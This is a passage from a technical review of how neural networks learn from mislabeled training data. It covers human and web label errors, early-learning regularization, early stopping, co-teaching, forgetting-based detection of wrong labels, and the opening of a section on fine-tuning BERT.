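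Smoothness also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. When Gamba and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a wrong one, wide networks still fitted the labels more smoothly than medium-sized networks did, but their test accuracy was close to chance. A smooth function extends wrong labels to nearby inputs as well as correct ones, so smoothness improves accuracy only where most nearby labels are correct.

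Gamba and colleagues conclude that accuracy around mislabeled pictures gets worse, based on large networks' predictions for altered copies of those pictures. This conflicts with the isolation account, under which accuracy should improve, at least for new photographs, which resemble a mislabeled picture less than its altered copies do.

### Do the internal features get better or worse?

*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) studies the last layer, which turns features into class scores, separately from the rest of the network, which produces the features. The researchers trained a ResNet18 on noisy CIFAR-10, where the last layer receives 512 numbers for each picture. At many points in training, they froze the features and trained a new last layer, called a linear probe, on them. If the probe is more accurate than the network, the features contain information that the network's own last layer isn't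 using well.

The probe predicted true labels more accurately than the network did, for both training and test pictures. The probe's accuracy leveled off while the network's test accuracy was falling, so much of the drop came from the last layer. This agrees with Stephenson and Lee, who removed the hump in test error by changing only the last layer.

Two other measures suggest that the features themselves got worse. One is the critical dimension, which is roughly the number of random directions the features must be projected onto for a flat boundary to separate the classes at least half the time. A higher value means the classes are harder to separate, and the value rose while test accuracy was falling.

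The critical dimension can rise even if the best possible classifier is as accurate as before. For example, if two neighboring clouds of points stretch parallel to the boundary between them, the boundary still separates them just as well, but the clouds overlap in more random projections. So the features may have become harder to use without losing information about the true classes, which would explain why the probe's accuracy leveled off instead of falling.

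The other measure is alignment, which is high when pictures with the same label have similar features and pictures with different labels do not. High alignment means a new last layer would learn those labels quickly. Alignment fell as test accuracy dropped. During the recovery, the features aligned better with the noisy training labels than with the true ones. The paper concludes that the wrong labels had come to dominate the updates to the last layer.

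This conflicts with the version of isolation that Gu and colleagues propose. If mislabeled pictures of cats stayed among the other cats, the features should align better with the true labels. In their own ResNet18 result, however, mislabeled pictures ended up near clean pictures of the class they were wrongly given, which agrees with *Two Speeds of Learning*.

*Two Speeds of Learning* conflicts less clearly with Kubo and colleagues, who also found that mislabeled pictures move away from clean ones of the same class, which would improve alignment with the noisy labels. They disagree about what this means for new pictures. Kubo and colleagues think the separation protects the general patterns, while *Two Speeds of Learning* treats the growing influence of wrong labels as a sign of unhealthy training. But test accuracy was rising at the time, and *Two Speeds of Learning* does not explain why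 updates dominated by wrong labels would make the network more accurate.

### A measurement that would tell the accounts apart

The most useful missing number is s at different points in training. An experimenter could estimate it by training many networks on the same pictures, each with a new random draw of wrong labels. A given test picture would then have a mislabeled nearest neighbor in some runs and a clean one in others. The difference in its error rate between the two groups would show how much a nearby wrong label matters, and averaging that difference over test pictures would estimate s.

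The experimenter should find the neighbors using the features of a separate network trained on clean labels, so that the wrong labels cannot affect which pictures count as close. The experimenter would save every network's predictions at the first minimum of test error, at the peak that follows and at the end of training. The three accounts predict different changes between the peak and the end.

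| Account | Test pictures near a mislabeled example | Test pictures near clean examples | Pictures that become correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Error falls | Error changes little | Mostly ones that were correct at the first minimum |
| Late learning | Error falls about as much as elsewhere | Error falls | Mostly ones the network had always got wrong |
| Smoothness | Error stays high | Error falls | Mostly ones that were correct at the first minimum |

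More than one explanation could be partly right, and the same data would show how much each contributes. The comparison has to use errors rather than loss, because test loss can fall without any prediction becoming correct.

Gamba and colleagues describe a similar test of whether predictions depend on how close a test picture is to a mislabeled one, but they ran the simpler experiment with 20 noisy classes instead. Stephenson and Lee used a suitable design, with ten runs per setting and new wrong labels in each run, but reported only overall error rates.

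The most direct evidence so far is in the last column of the table. Stern and colleagues found that most of the pictures gained in the second rise in accuracy were ones the network had previously got wrong, which favors late learning. Repeating their comparison with a constant learning rate would show whether the result depends on the jumps in their schedule.

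## Labels from web searches and crowd workers

Most of the image experiments described so far used artificial errors that were unrelated to what is in the picture. Real errors usually have a cause, such as a search for "ladybug" that returns a photograph of a fly, or a worker who mistakes a blurry truck for a car. Two datasets with known errors of this kind let researchers check whether networks still fit correct labels first.

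### Wrong images from Google searches

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, built training sets in which they could control the share of wrong labels from the web. They started from two carefully labeled collections: Mini-ImageNet, with photographs of 100 kinds of objects, and Stanford Cars, with 196 models of car. For each class, they searched Google for its name and for pictures similar to the existing ones. Three to five workers then judged whether each image matched its label, and the majority decided. In about 800,000 judgments on 212,588 images, the workers found 54,400 wrongly labeled images for Mini-ImageNet and 12,629 for Stanford Cars.

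To create 40% noise, the researchers replaced 40% of the original images with wrongly labeled web images. They made ten versions of each dataset, with noise rates from 0% to 80%, and matching versions with symmetric noise. Many of the web images belong to no class in the dataset. For example, Mini-ImageNet has no class for flies, so a network cannot predict the true label of a fly labeled "ladybug", and the retained fraction R is undefined for that image.

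The table shows accuracy on correctly labeled held-out images at 40% noise. Some networks started from random weights and others from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

| Dataset and starting weights | Symmetric noise, best | Symmetric noise, final | Web noise, best | Web noise, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, random | 56.9% | 43.5% | 64.5% | 54.7% |
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained | 81.6% | 61.0% | 80.7% | 74.0% |
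| Stanford Cars, random | 40.4% | 37.2% | 77.4% | 76.9% |
| Stanford Cars, pretrained | 69.3% | 56.8% | 82.2% | 81.4% |

Web errors did less damage by the end of training in all four cases. The contrast was also large for pretrained networks on Mini-ImageNet with 80% of the labels wrong. Accuracy peaked at about 76% under both kinds of noise, then fell to 19.7% with symmetric noise but only to 64.6% with web noise. The high peaks are partly explained by pretraining, since Mini-ImageNet's pictures come from ImageNet and the networks had already learned the classes. Web noise also did less damage when Jiang and colleagues built the training sets entirely from web images, so the result does not depend on mixing pictures from two sources.

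They also concluded that networks may not learn patterns first under web noise. They reasoned that if a network finds good patterns early and then memorizes wrong labels, its accuracy should drop a lot after its peak. The drop was much smaller with web noise than with symmetric noise, and close to zero on Stanford Cars. They suggested that web images are too varied for a network to pick out the useful patterns easily.

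Based on the same results, they warned that early stopping may be less effective on web noise. The table supports this for Stanford Cars, where stopping at the best epoch gained less than one percentage point, but on Mini-ImageNet it gained 6.7 points with pretraining and 9.8 without.

The conclusion about learning order is much weaker, because the experiment did not track clean and mislabeled examples separately. How far accuracy falls depends on both when the network memorizes wrong labels and how much harm they do. A network that has memorized the label "ladybug" for a photo of a fly may call other flies ladybugs, but the test set has no fly class. Accuracy could therefore stay high even if the network learned every correct label before memorizing the wrong ones.

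The size of the fall is also an unreliable guide to whether networks learn patterns first under symmetric noise. When networks were trained on Stanford Cars from random weights with 30% symmetric noise, accuracy fell only from 62.7% to 62.6%. By the same reasoning, this small fall would mean that the networks did not learn patterns first under random errors either.

### Mistakes by crowd workers

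For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the training pictures of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The relabeled datasets are called CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. Researchers can see which of the workers' labels are wrong by comparing them with the original labels.

Each CIFAR-10 picture got labels from three workers, and about 18% of the individual labels were wrong. A majority vote cut the noise rate to 9.03%. A deliberately difficult version, CIFAR-10N Worst, uses a wrong label whenever any worker gave one, which raises the noise rate to 40.21%. CIFAR-100 pictures got one label each, and 40.20% of these were wrong.

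According to the published figures, all three workers agreed on 60.27% of the pictures and were all correct on 59.79%, so they agreed on a wrong label for 0.48%, or about 240 pictures. If the errors had been symmetric and independent, we would expect only about three such pictures. Some of the 240 may be mistakes in the original CIFAR-10 labels, but people clearly tend to confuse the same classes.

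Wei and colleagues tested whether the errors also depended on the individual picture. They used the features of a network trained on the original labels to divide each class into five groups of similar-looking pictures, and found that the mix of wrong labels differed from group to group. They then created synthetic labels that reproduced how often people confused each pair of classes but ignored the individual picture. The human labels differed from these synthetic ones far more than chance would explain (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶).

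Li and Zhu (2024), in *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, looked at which pictures people mislabel. For each picture in CIFAR-10N Worst, they divided its total squared distance from pictures of its own class by its total squared distance from pictures of all other classes. A high ratio means a picture is unusual for its class or resembles other classes. The noise rate rose with this ratio but stayed well below 100% even at the highest ratios. Symmetric noise showed no such trend.

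#### Human and synthetic errors at the same noise rate

Human errors lowered accuracy more than the synthetic errors that copied the same class confusions. With the original CIFAR-10 labels, a ResNet-34 reached 92.9% test accuracy. At a noise rate of about 9%, it reached 92.1% with synthetic errors and 87.8% with human ones. At 40%, it reached 86.7% with synthetic errors and 77.7% with human ones. On CIFAR-100, the difference in accuracy between synthetic and human errors was only 1.2 percentage points.

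Wei and colleagues also compared memorization of human and synthetic labels on CIFAR-10 at equal noise rates. They counted an example as memorized once the network gave any class a probability above 95%, which is different from the memorized fraction M. By this measure, the network memorized more easily with human labels. They attribute this to people mislabeling ambiguous or misleading pictures, where the wrong label is easier to fit.

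Real errors did less harm than artificial ones in the web experiment and more harm in this one, probably because the mislabeled pictures come from different sources. Many wrong web images show things that are absent from the test set. In CIFAR-10N, every mislabeled picture belongs to one of the other nine classes, and the test set contains pictures that people would confuse in the same way. The artificial errors also differed between the studies, since Jiang and colleagues used symmetric noise while Wei and colleagues matched the class confusions in the human labels.

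### When a mistake is a pattern

If annotators keep labeling dark dogs "cat", as in the earlier example, a network can learn the mistake as a rule and apply it to new pictures.

Suppose a two-class training set has 1,000 pictures of dogs. Of these, 900 show ordinary dogs, all labeled "dog". The other 100 show dark dogs, with 70 labeled "cat" and 30 labeled "dog". Then 7% of all the dog pictures are mislabeled, but 70% of the pictures of dark dogs are.

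All dogs share some features, such as the shape of the snout. We can add up the pulls along these features as in the earlier 80/20 example. At the start, when the network gives each class a probability of 0.5, they total 465 toward "dog" and 35 toward "cat". The network therefore begins to classify all dogs correctly, including the dark ones.

Dark dogs also share a feature that other dogs lack, their dark color. Only the 100 dark dogs contribute along this feature. Let q be the probability that the network assigns to "dog" for a dark dog.

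| q for dark dogs | Pull toward "dog", 30 × (1 − q) | Pull toward "cat", 70 × q | Net pull toward "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 35 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 63 | −60 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 21 | 0 |

The better the network gets at recognizing dark dogs, the harder their labels push it toward "cat". The pushes toward "cat" and "dog" balance at q = 0.3, where the network classifies every dark dog as a cat. It then matches all 70 wrong labels without having memorized any individual picture. To fit the 30 correct labels too, it has to memorize each of those pictures. The network therefore fits the wrong labels in this group before the correct ones.

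The error also carries over to new pictures. If 10% of the dogs in new pictures are dark, the network misclassifies 10% of the dogs, although only 7% of the training labels for dogs were wrong. If the same number of wrong labels had been spread randomly across all dogs, most dark dogs would also have had correct labels, and the network could have learned to classify all dogs correctly before memorizing any wrong labels.

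Early stopping can help if it ends training before the network learns to call dark dogs cats. But using held-out labels from the same annotators to choose when to stop would favor stopping too late. On images of dogs, the predictions of a network that calls dark dogs cats differ from 3% of those labels, while the predictions of one that gets every dog right differ from 7%.

The network can also learn the mistake from the start of training. If dark dogs look more like cats than like other dogs, training on correctly labeled cats also makes the network more likely to classify dark dogs as cats, and the features that dogs share may be too weak to prevent this.

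This can affect a whole class. In CIFAR-100N, the most common label was wrong for pictures of each of streetcars, shrews and pine trees. This is more serious than pair-flip noise at 40%, where wrong labels also follow a pattern but most labels are still correct. Mistakes can also be concentrated in part of a class. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) describes "noise clusters", which form because pictures that are hard to label tend to have similar features. A language model could learn a bias in the same way if many of the people who compare its answers share it.

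### The learning order under instance-dependent noise

Despite such exceptions, correct labels still come first on average in CIFAR-10N Worst. Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on it and measured how strongly each training step pushed a picture toward each class. For a class c, their measure is the average of

(gradient of the loss if the label were c) · (gradient of the training batch)

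A larger value means that training is raising the probability of c faster. Early in training, the value was highest for the true class, on both clean and mislabeled pictures. Later, on mislabeled pictures, the value was higher for the given label than for the true class. The same order appears under symmetric noise. This result is stronger evidence than the fall in accuracy after a peak, because the researchers measured clean and mislabeled pictures separately.

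However, the advantage of the true class can be small. For a set of cats labeled "dog" that had a high loss early in training, the probability of "cat" rose only slightly faster than that of "dog". An average over many pictures could also hide groups, like the dark dogs, where the order is reversed.

*Fisher Rank Inflation* suggests that networks fit human labeling errors in more than one way. On CIFAR-10N Worst, mislabeled pictures made up 39.7% of the pictures examined but 94.4% of the 100 that contributed most to the spread of the training gradients. The network apparently fitted the errors among those 100 individually. But a randomly chosen mislabeled picture contributed more than a randomly chosen clean one only 60.8% of the time, compared with 68.1% under 50% symmetric noise. Many human errors therefore look like clean examples by this measure, as we would expect if the network fitted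 them through shared patterns.

In *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence that networks learn some wrong labels early. They gave 20,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures wrong labels that depended on the picture, trained a network, and recorded when it first predicted each picture's given label in two consecutive epochs. They then sorted the mislabeled pictures into five groups of 4,000, from the earliest learned to the latest.

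They added each group separately to the 30,000 clean pictures and trained new networks from scratch. All five training sets had a noise rate of about 12%, but test accuracy was lowest with the group that the first network had learned earliest. Even a network that had already trained on the clean pictures learned this group fastest.

Mislabeled pictures that a network learns early often contain a strong cue for the wrong class, such as an airplane over the sea labeled "ship". In a run with 20% noise, Yuan and colleagues measured whether each mislabeled picture was closer to the center of its wrong class or its true class. Among early-learned errors, 53.8% were closer to the wrong class, compared with 5.4% of other errors. Unlike the drop in test accuracy, this result is partly circular, because the distances come from the features of a network that was already predicting the wrong labels for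 the early-learned errors.

These wrong labels were synthetic, so it is less clear how common such errors are in human labels. Li and Zhu compared one kind of synthetic instance-dependent noise with the human labels in CIFAR-10N and found that the synthetic errors were much more concentrated in unusual pictures. Some methods for producing this noise are also more realistic than others. Islam and colleagues create wrong labels by degrading the pictures, and they found that these labels matched the spread of human answers more closely than labels from an older method at all three noise rates tested.

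### Rare examples that look mislabeled

A correct label can be as hard to fit as a wrong one. Suppose a training set contains one hairless dog, correctly labeled, that looks more like the cats than like the other dogs. Training on the cats pushes the network to predict "cat" for this picture, and the network can learn "dog" only from the picture's own details. Almost the same is true of a cat mislabeled "dog". The network fits both labels late, and both have a high loss until then.

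This also happened with human labels in the CIFAR-10N experiment, where Pan and colleagues found correctly labeled dogs whose average loss over the first 30 epochs was as high as that of many mislabeled cats. But the predictions for the two groups changed differently. For the correctly labeled dogs, the probability of "dog" rose faster than that of any other class, even while it was still low.

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) describes the same difficulty with entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes. Entropy usually falls for clean examples during training and stays high for mislabeled ones. But entropy could not reliably separate a picture of a mole mislabeled as melanoma from a correctly labeled one that was hard to classify. Tracking whether predictions matched the given label during training was more informative.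 Predictions for mislabeled examples mostly differed from the label throughout, while those for hard clean examples matched it some of the time.

*Fisher Rank Inflation* reports a clearer separation on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise. Mislabeled pictures that the network had memorized contributed strongly to the spread of the gradients, while the clean pictures with the highest loss contributed almost nothing. But this compares wrong labels the network had already fitted with the correct labels it had fitted least, so it does not show whether a rare, correctly labeled picture would still differ from a mislabeled one once the network had memorized it.

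Difficult examples are not necessarily mislabeled in preference data either, where each label marks the better of two answers. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), training on difficult examples made models worse. To test whether wrong labels were the cause, the researchers flipped the labels of the hardest 40%. Performance still dropped, which suggests that label errors were not the main cause.

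Researchers who use learning speed to clean a dataset can confuse rare examples with mislabeled ones. *Late Stopping* (2023) describes a method for keeping more of the hard clean examples that other methods discard. It trains the network for longer and records how many epochs pass before the network consistently predicts each given label. This helps when the network learns hard clean examples before it memorizes wrong labels, but Yuan and colleagues' results show that networks learn some wrong labels early. In the dark-dog example, a filter that kept only the labels learned first could keep all 70 wrong labels and discard the 30 correct ones.

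## Methods that stop or correct training before memorization

Because a network usually fits correct labels first, its early predictions help identify which labels are wrong. Researchers have used these predictions to change the loss, decide when to stop training, and choose which examples to train on. These methods can fail when the network learns some wrong labels early or some correct ones late.

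### Early-learning regularization

Stopping early limits memorization but leaves some correct labels unlearned. Liu and colleagues developed early-learning regularization (ELR) to let a network keep learning from clean examples without memorizing wrong labels. For each training picture, ELR stores a running average of the network's past predictions, called the target. It adds a term to the loss that is lower when the network's current prediction is closer to the target.

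Let p be the network's current class probabilities for a picture and t the target. After each new prediction,

new t = β × old t + (1 − β) × p

where β is between 0 and 1. Suppose β is 0.7 and the target for "cat" is 0.90. If the network's next prediction for "cat" drops to 0.50, the target falls only to 0.78.

The loss on a picture is

−log p(given label) + λ log(1 − A), with A = Σₖ p(k) t(k)

where λ sets the strength of the added term. A is close to 1 when the prediction and the target both put nearly all their probability on the same class. The logarithm is then strongly negative, so the loss is lower.

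#### How the added term changes the pulls

The added term keeps clean examples pulling after the network fits them, and it counteracts the pull of wrong labels. At each training step, it pushes the score of class c up by an amount proportional to

λ × p(c) × (t(c) − A) / (1 − A)

This is positive for the class the target favors. With two classes and a target equal to the current prediction, it simplifies to λ(q − 0.5), where q is the probability of the true class. The table applies this to a photograph of a cat, with λ = 3. A positive number means a push toward "cat".

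| q for "cat" | Added push, 3 × (q − 0.5) | Total if labeled "cat", (1 − q) + added push | Total if labeled "truck", −q + added push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | +1.2 | +1.3 | +0.3 |
| 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −1.1 |

At q = 0.5 the added term is zero, so training starts as usual and the clean examples raise q. Once q passes 0.75, even a cat labeled "truck" pushes the network toward "cat". At q = 0.9, a correctly labeled cat pushes with a strength of 1.3, compared with 0.1 under plain cross-entropy. In the earlier example with 80 clean and 20 mislabeled examples, the pushes canceled at q = 0.8, but with the added term they would total 90 toward the correct separation.

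The logarithm keeps the added push from fading as the network becomes confident. At q = 0.99 the push is 1.47, but without the logarithm it would be 0.03. Liu and colleagues also tried penalizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, but the network then overfitted the targets.

The last row of the table shows how ELR can reinforce a network's mistakes. If the network gives "cat" a probability of only 20% for an image of a cat, the added term pushes the prediction further from the truth, even when the label is correct. It could weaken the influence of the correct label on the hairless dog that looks like a cat, or reinforce the wrong label "ship" on an airplane over the sea. The target also follows the network's predictions, so if they drift to a wrong label and stay there, the target eventually does too.

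#### How much it helps, and what has overtaken it

Liu and colleagues tested ELR with a ResNet-34 and symmetric noise. The table shows test accuracy. Some replaced labels match the true ones by chance, so at 80% noise only about 72% of the CIFAR-10 labels are wrong.

| Share of labels replaced | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, ELR | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, ELR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
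| 20% | 87.0% | 91.2% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| 40% | 81.9% | 89.2% | 48.2% | 68.3% |
| 60% | 74.1% | 86.1% | 37.4% | 59.3% |
| 80% | 53.8% | 73.9% | 18.1% | 29.8% |

ELR was more accurate than early stopping alone in experiments by Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025). In *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and recorded the accuracy at the best epoch of each run. With 40% symmetric noise, it was 81.8% with cross-entropy and 90.8% with ELR. The advantage held when the label errors depended on the image: with 40% synthetic instance-dependent noise, accuracy was 80.9% with cross-entropy and 90.4% with ELR.

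A stronger version, ELR+, uses two networks that supply each other's targets. It also averages each network's weights over time and applies mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures and their labels. With 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels replaced, these additions raised accuracy from 72.5% to 88.6%. Mixup alone raised it to 81.4%, which suggests that much of the gain came from a technique that does not rely on networks learning correct labels first.

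Newer methods do considerably better. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) report 96.3% accuracy for XMix on CIFAR-10 at the same nominal noise rate of 80%. They list 95.5% for ProMix (2023), while Liu and colleagues reported 91.1% for ELR+. On the human labels of CIFAR-10N Worst, XMix reaches 96.4%, ProMix 96.3% and ELR+ 91.1%. XMix and ProMix train on labels that seem correct and use the network's predictions to replace many of the others. XMix also uses features from DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without labels, so its results depend partly on data outside the noisy dataset.

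These scores depend heavily on the amount of training. In the XMix comparison, ProMix has a 600-epoch training schedule. In *HamBR*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) limited every method to 30 epochs with a pretrained ResNet-18. At 80% noise, ProMix reached only 68.7%, while their own method reached 80.3%.

It is less clear whether methods that change only the loss have improved on ELR. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reports 83.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 60% symmetric noise, higher than the other losses tested in the paper. Liu and colleagues reported 86.1% for ELR at the same nominal rate, but the experimental setups differ too much to rank the two.

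### Early stopping with clean held-out labels

Early stopping is simpler if some correctly labeled examples are available for the validation set. It works if the network has learned most of the useful patterns and memorized few wrong labels by the epoch with the lowest validation error.

Correct held-out labels are especially useful when mistakes follow a pattern. In the dark-dog example, they would reveal that a network calls dark dogs cats, if the held-out set contained enough dark dogs.

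A small held-out set gives an imprecise estimate of the network's error. With 1,000 pictures and a true error of 20%, the measured error typically varies by about 1.3 percentage points, and with 100 pictures by about 4. But a larger set leaves fewer examples for training. In experiments by Yuan, Feng and Liu, increasing the held-out share of CIFAR-10 from 5% to 30% lowered the selected network's test accuracy from 80.3% to 77.4%.

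In the narrow band of noise rates that Stephenson and Lee found, early stopping also misses a better network that training would reach in the second descent. Training for much longer and keeping the best weights would avoid this, but the extra training might bring no improvement.

### Stopping without any correct labels

#### Watching predictions change

Label Wave, which performed well in the MNIST experiments, tracks how many training examples have predictions that change from one epoch to the next, and keeps the weights from the first minimum of that number. Yuan, Feng and Liu average the number over several epochs to smooth out random fluctuations, and they end training a set number of epochs after the average stops falling.

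To see why the number rises again, they counted the clean examples that a network classified correctly in eight consecutive epochs. After the epoch with the best test accuracy, more than half of the clean examples did not meet this criterion. Fitting wrong labels therefore also disrupts predictions on clean examples, so one can detect when memorization starts without knowing which labels are wrong.

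Under several kinds of label noise, the rule selected networks nearly as accurate as those from the best epoch. On CIFAR-10, at noise rates from 20% to 80%, the gap was at most 0.93 percentage points with symmetric noise and 0.88 with synthetic instance-dependent noise. With human labels from CIFAR-10N Worst, the gap was 0.25 points. The rule also left all the data available for training. At 40% symmetric noise, it selected a network with 81.6% accuracy, compared with 80.3% when 5% of the data was held out.

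Label Wave may find no suitable stopping point when there is very little label noise or when strong regularization keeps the noise from disrupting predictions. Yuan, Feng and Liu point out that early stopping may be unnecessary in those cases. Label Wave would stop too soon if noise disrupted predictions but a second descent then brought test error below its first minimum, because the method looks for only the first minimum in prediction changes.

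#### Testing the network on random labels

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2023) measure how easily a network learns a new wrong label. They trained one GoogLeNet image network on correct CIFAR-10 labels and another on data with 50% label noise. They then trained each on a single picture of a deer labeled "cat". The network trained on correct labels took 99 steps to memorize the wrong label, while the one trained on noisy labels took two.

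To track this during training, they assign random labels to a small batch of pictures. After each epoch, they take one training step on a copy of the network using this batch and record how much the loss falls. The main network never trains on the random labels. Their measure, called susceptibility, is the average over all epochs so far:

ζ(t) = (1/t) × Σ (loss on the random batch before the step − loss after the step)

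High susceptibility means that the network fits random labels easily. Across many kinds of networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, susceptibility correlated with the memorized fraction at 0.88. For a ResNet, it rose sharply when memorization did, which suggested stopping before that point. For MobileNet, a smaller image network, both susceptibility and the memorized fraction supported using the final weights, so susceptibility can also indicate that early stopping is unnecessary.

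Forouzesh and colleagues look for networks with both low susceptibility and high training accuracy. They include training accuracy because an untrained network may also be slow to fit random labels. Networks chosen this way had an average test accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 77.9% when the true labels were used to choose networks by their accuracy on clean examples and the memorized fraction.

"Low" and "high" are relative to the other networks tested, so there is no fixed cutoff for a single run. The averaging also delays the warning. If the loss falls by 0.01 per step for 100 epochs and then by 0.10 per step for ten, ζ rises only from 0.01 to 0.018. Random labels also imitate patterned mistakes poorly. A network that has learned to call all dark dogs cats might not fit random labels any faster. Still, the method did help to select networks on several datasets with real labeling errors.

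### Training only on examples with a small loss

Another approach is to keep training but leave out examples with a high loss, since their labels are more likely to be wrong. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* proves that loss can perfectly separate clean and mislabeled examples in its convolutional model, but the two groups' losses overlap on real data.

Co-teaching, introduced by Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, trains two networks with different starting weights. For every batch, each network picks the examples on which its own loss is smallest, and the other network trains on them. The share of the batch that each network keeps after T epochs is

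R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1)

where τ is usually set to the noise rate. At 50% noise, each network keeps 96 examples from a batch of 128 after five epochs and 64 from epoch ten onward. Early on, it is safe to keep most of the examples because the networks have not started to memorize. Later, the networks have to drop more of them before they fit the wrong labels.

When a single network selects its own training examples, training on a wrong label lowers its loss on that example and makes the network more likely to select it again. Co-teaching weakens this loop by having two networks exchange examples, because networks with different starting weights make somewhat different mistakes. On CIFAR-10 with 45% pair-flip noise, accuracy was 49.5% with ordinary training and 72.6% with co-teaching. MentorNet, an earlier method, reached 58.1% in this comparison, using one network and small-loss selection.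 With 50% symmetric noise, the gap between co-teaching and MentorNet was only 2.9 points.

The exchange cannot correct a mistake that both networks make. For example, both could learn to call dark dogs cats and keep passing each other pictures with that wrong label. Small-loss selection can also keep mislabeled pictures that networks learn early, since their loss is low.

Co-teaching needs an estimate of the noise rate, but dropping exactly that share of examples is not always best. If half of a batch is mislabeled and each network drops half, every clean example it drops means it keeps a mislabeled one. On MNIST with 50% symmetric noise, dropping 62.5% of examples instead of 50% raised accuracy from 91.3% to 98.6%. Dropping 75% lowered it to 79.4% because too few examples remained.

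#### The correct labels that selection discards

Selection errors show up in a method's precision, the share of selected labels that are correct, and its recall, the share of correct labels that it selects. Li, Lu and colleagues measured both for DivideMix, a 2020 method that separates low-loss from high-loss examples and treats the high-loss ones as unlabeled. On CIFAR-10 at 20% nominal noise, its precision was 99.3% and its recall 84.5%. At 80% noise, precision was 80.3% and recall 52.7%, so it set aside almost half of the correct labels.

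Networks learn some classes more easily than others, so selecting low-loss examples can leave very few from the difficult classes. Peng and colleagues note that correctly labeled examples near the boundary between classes often have losses similar to those of mislabeled examples. Rare examples with correct labels can also be hard to distinguish from mislabeled ones by their loss.

XMix recovers some of the discarded labels. For each selected picture, it finds the ten nearest neighbors by DINOv2 features and adds those with the same given label. For the class with the fewest selected examples, it searches 20 neighbors instead. Adding this to DivideMix at 80% noise raised recall to 95.7% but lowered precision to 65.8%. Test accuracy still rose from 93.2% to 94.4%, partly because of a new way of labeling the remaining pictures. At this noise rate, recovering correct labels apparently mattered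 more than keeping out every wrong one.

This repair relies on similar pictures belonging to the same class. It could also spread a systematic mistake. If dark dogs are often labeled "cat", for example, the neighbors of one such dog are likely to include others with the same wrong label.

### Seeing which labels the network forgets

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, let the network memorize wrong labels and then track which ones it forgets. They split the training data in half and train on the first half until the network fits every given label, then continue training on only the second half. For each example in the first half, they record the epoch after which the network never again predicts that example's given label.

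Networks tend to forget mislabeled examples first. If a picture of a cat in the first half is labeled "truck", the network no longer trains on it during the second stage, so nothing reinforces the details it used to memorize the label. But the network does train on many other cats, which push the features they share with this picture back toward "cat". A rare but correctly labeled animal has few similar pictures in the second half, so the network's prediction for it changes more slowly.

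Maini and colleagues prove a version of this result for a linear classifier, assuming that the second half contains no mislabeled or rare examples. If the second stage continues indefinitely, the classifier eventually forgets the rare examples too, so the order of forgetting is most useful early in that stage.

They tested the method by mislabeling 10% of the examples in both halves of several datasets. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a measure ranks a random mislabeled example as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

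| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| How late the network learns the given label | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| How few epochs it predicts the given label in the first stage | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| How little confidence it has in the given label during the first stage | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| How early it forgets the given label in the second stage | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.958 | 0.926 |

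Forgetting time was much better than learning time at finding mislabeled examples, but another measure from the first stage did slightly better on each dataset. The main advantage of forgetting time is that it separates mislabeled examples from rare ones. In a version of CIFAR-100 with some deliberately rare subgroups, the network learned the rare examples late but did not forget them especially early. When the training data contained wrong labels, removing the examples that the network forgot first improved test accuracy, while removing those it learned last was little better than removing examples at random.

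The method can still flag unusual examples that are correctly labeled. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horses from airplanes, it quickly forgot horses against the sky and airplanes against green backgrounds, evidently because it had relied on the background. Removing those pictures as mislabeled would discard some of the examples most useful for correcting this flaw.

The results also depend on the learning rate in the second stage. At a very low rate, the network can learn the second half without forgetting the first, while at a very high rate it can forget almost everything. Maini and colleagues found the method reliable at rates similar to those of the first stage.

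Patterned mistakes could reverse the order of forgetting. If most dark dogs in the second half are also labeled "cat", they will reinforce the wrong labels from the first half. The network would then probably forget the correctly labeled dark dogs first, and a filter based on forgetting time would remove the correct labels.

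## Pretrained language models fine-tuned on wrong labels

Most of the networks described so far started from random weights and saw each example dozens or thousands of times. Language models are usually pretrained to predict words in a huge body of text, then fine-tuned for a task, often in only one to five epochs. Pretrained models still tend to fit correct labels first, but memorization can begin after a few epochs, and a model can learn its labeler's mistakes before it has seen any example twice.

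### BERT's plateau between learning and memorizing

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, to find names in news articles. Every word has a label such as "person", "location" or "not a name", and they randomly changed some of these labels, at noise levels from 0% to 50%. They describe three phases:

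- Fitting starts at once. Training and validation scores rise quickly, and within the first epochs BERT learns most of the training examples it will ever learn.
- Settling follows. Both scores level off, and in epochs 3 and 4 BERT learned no new training examples at any noise level.
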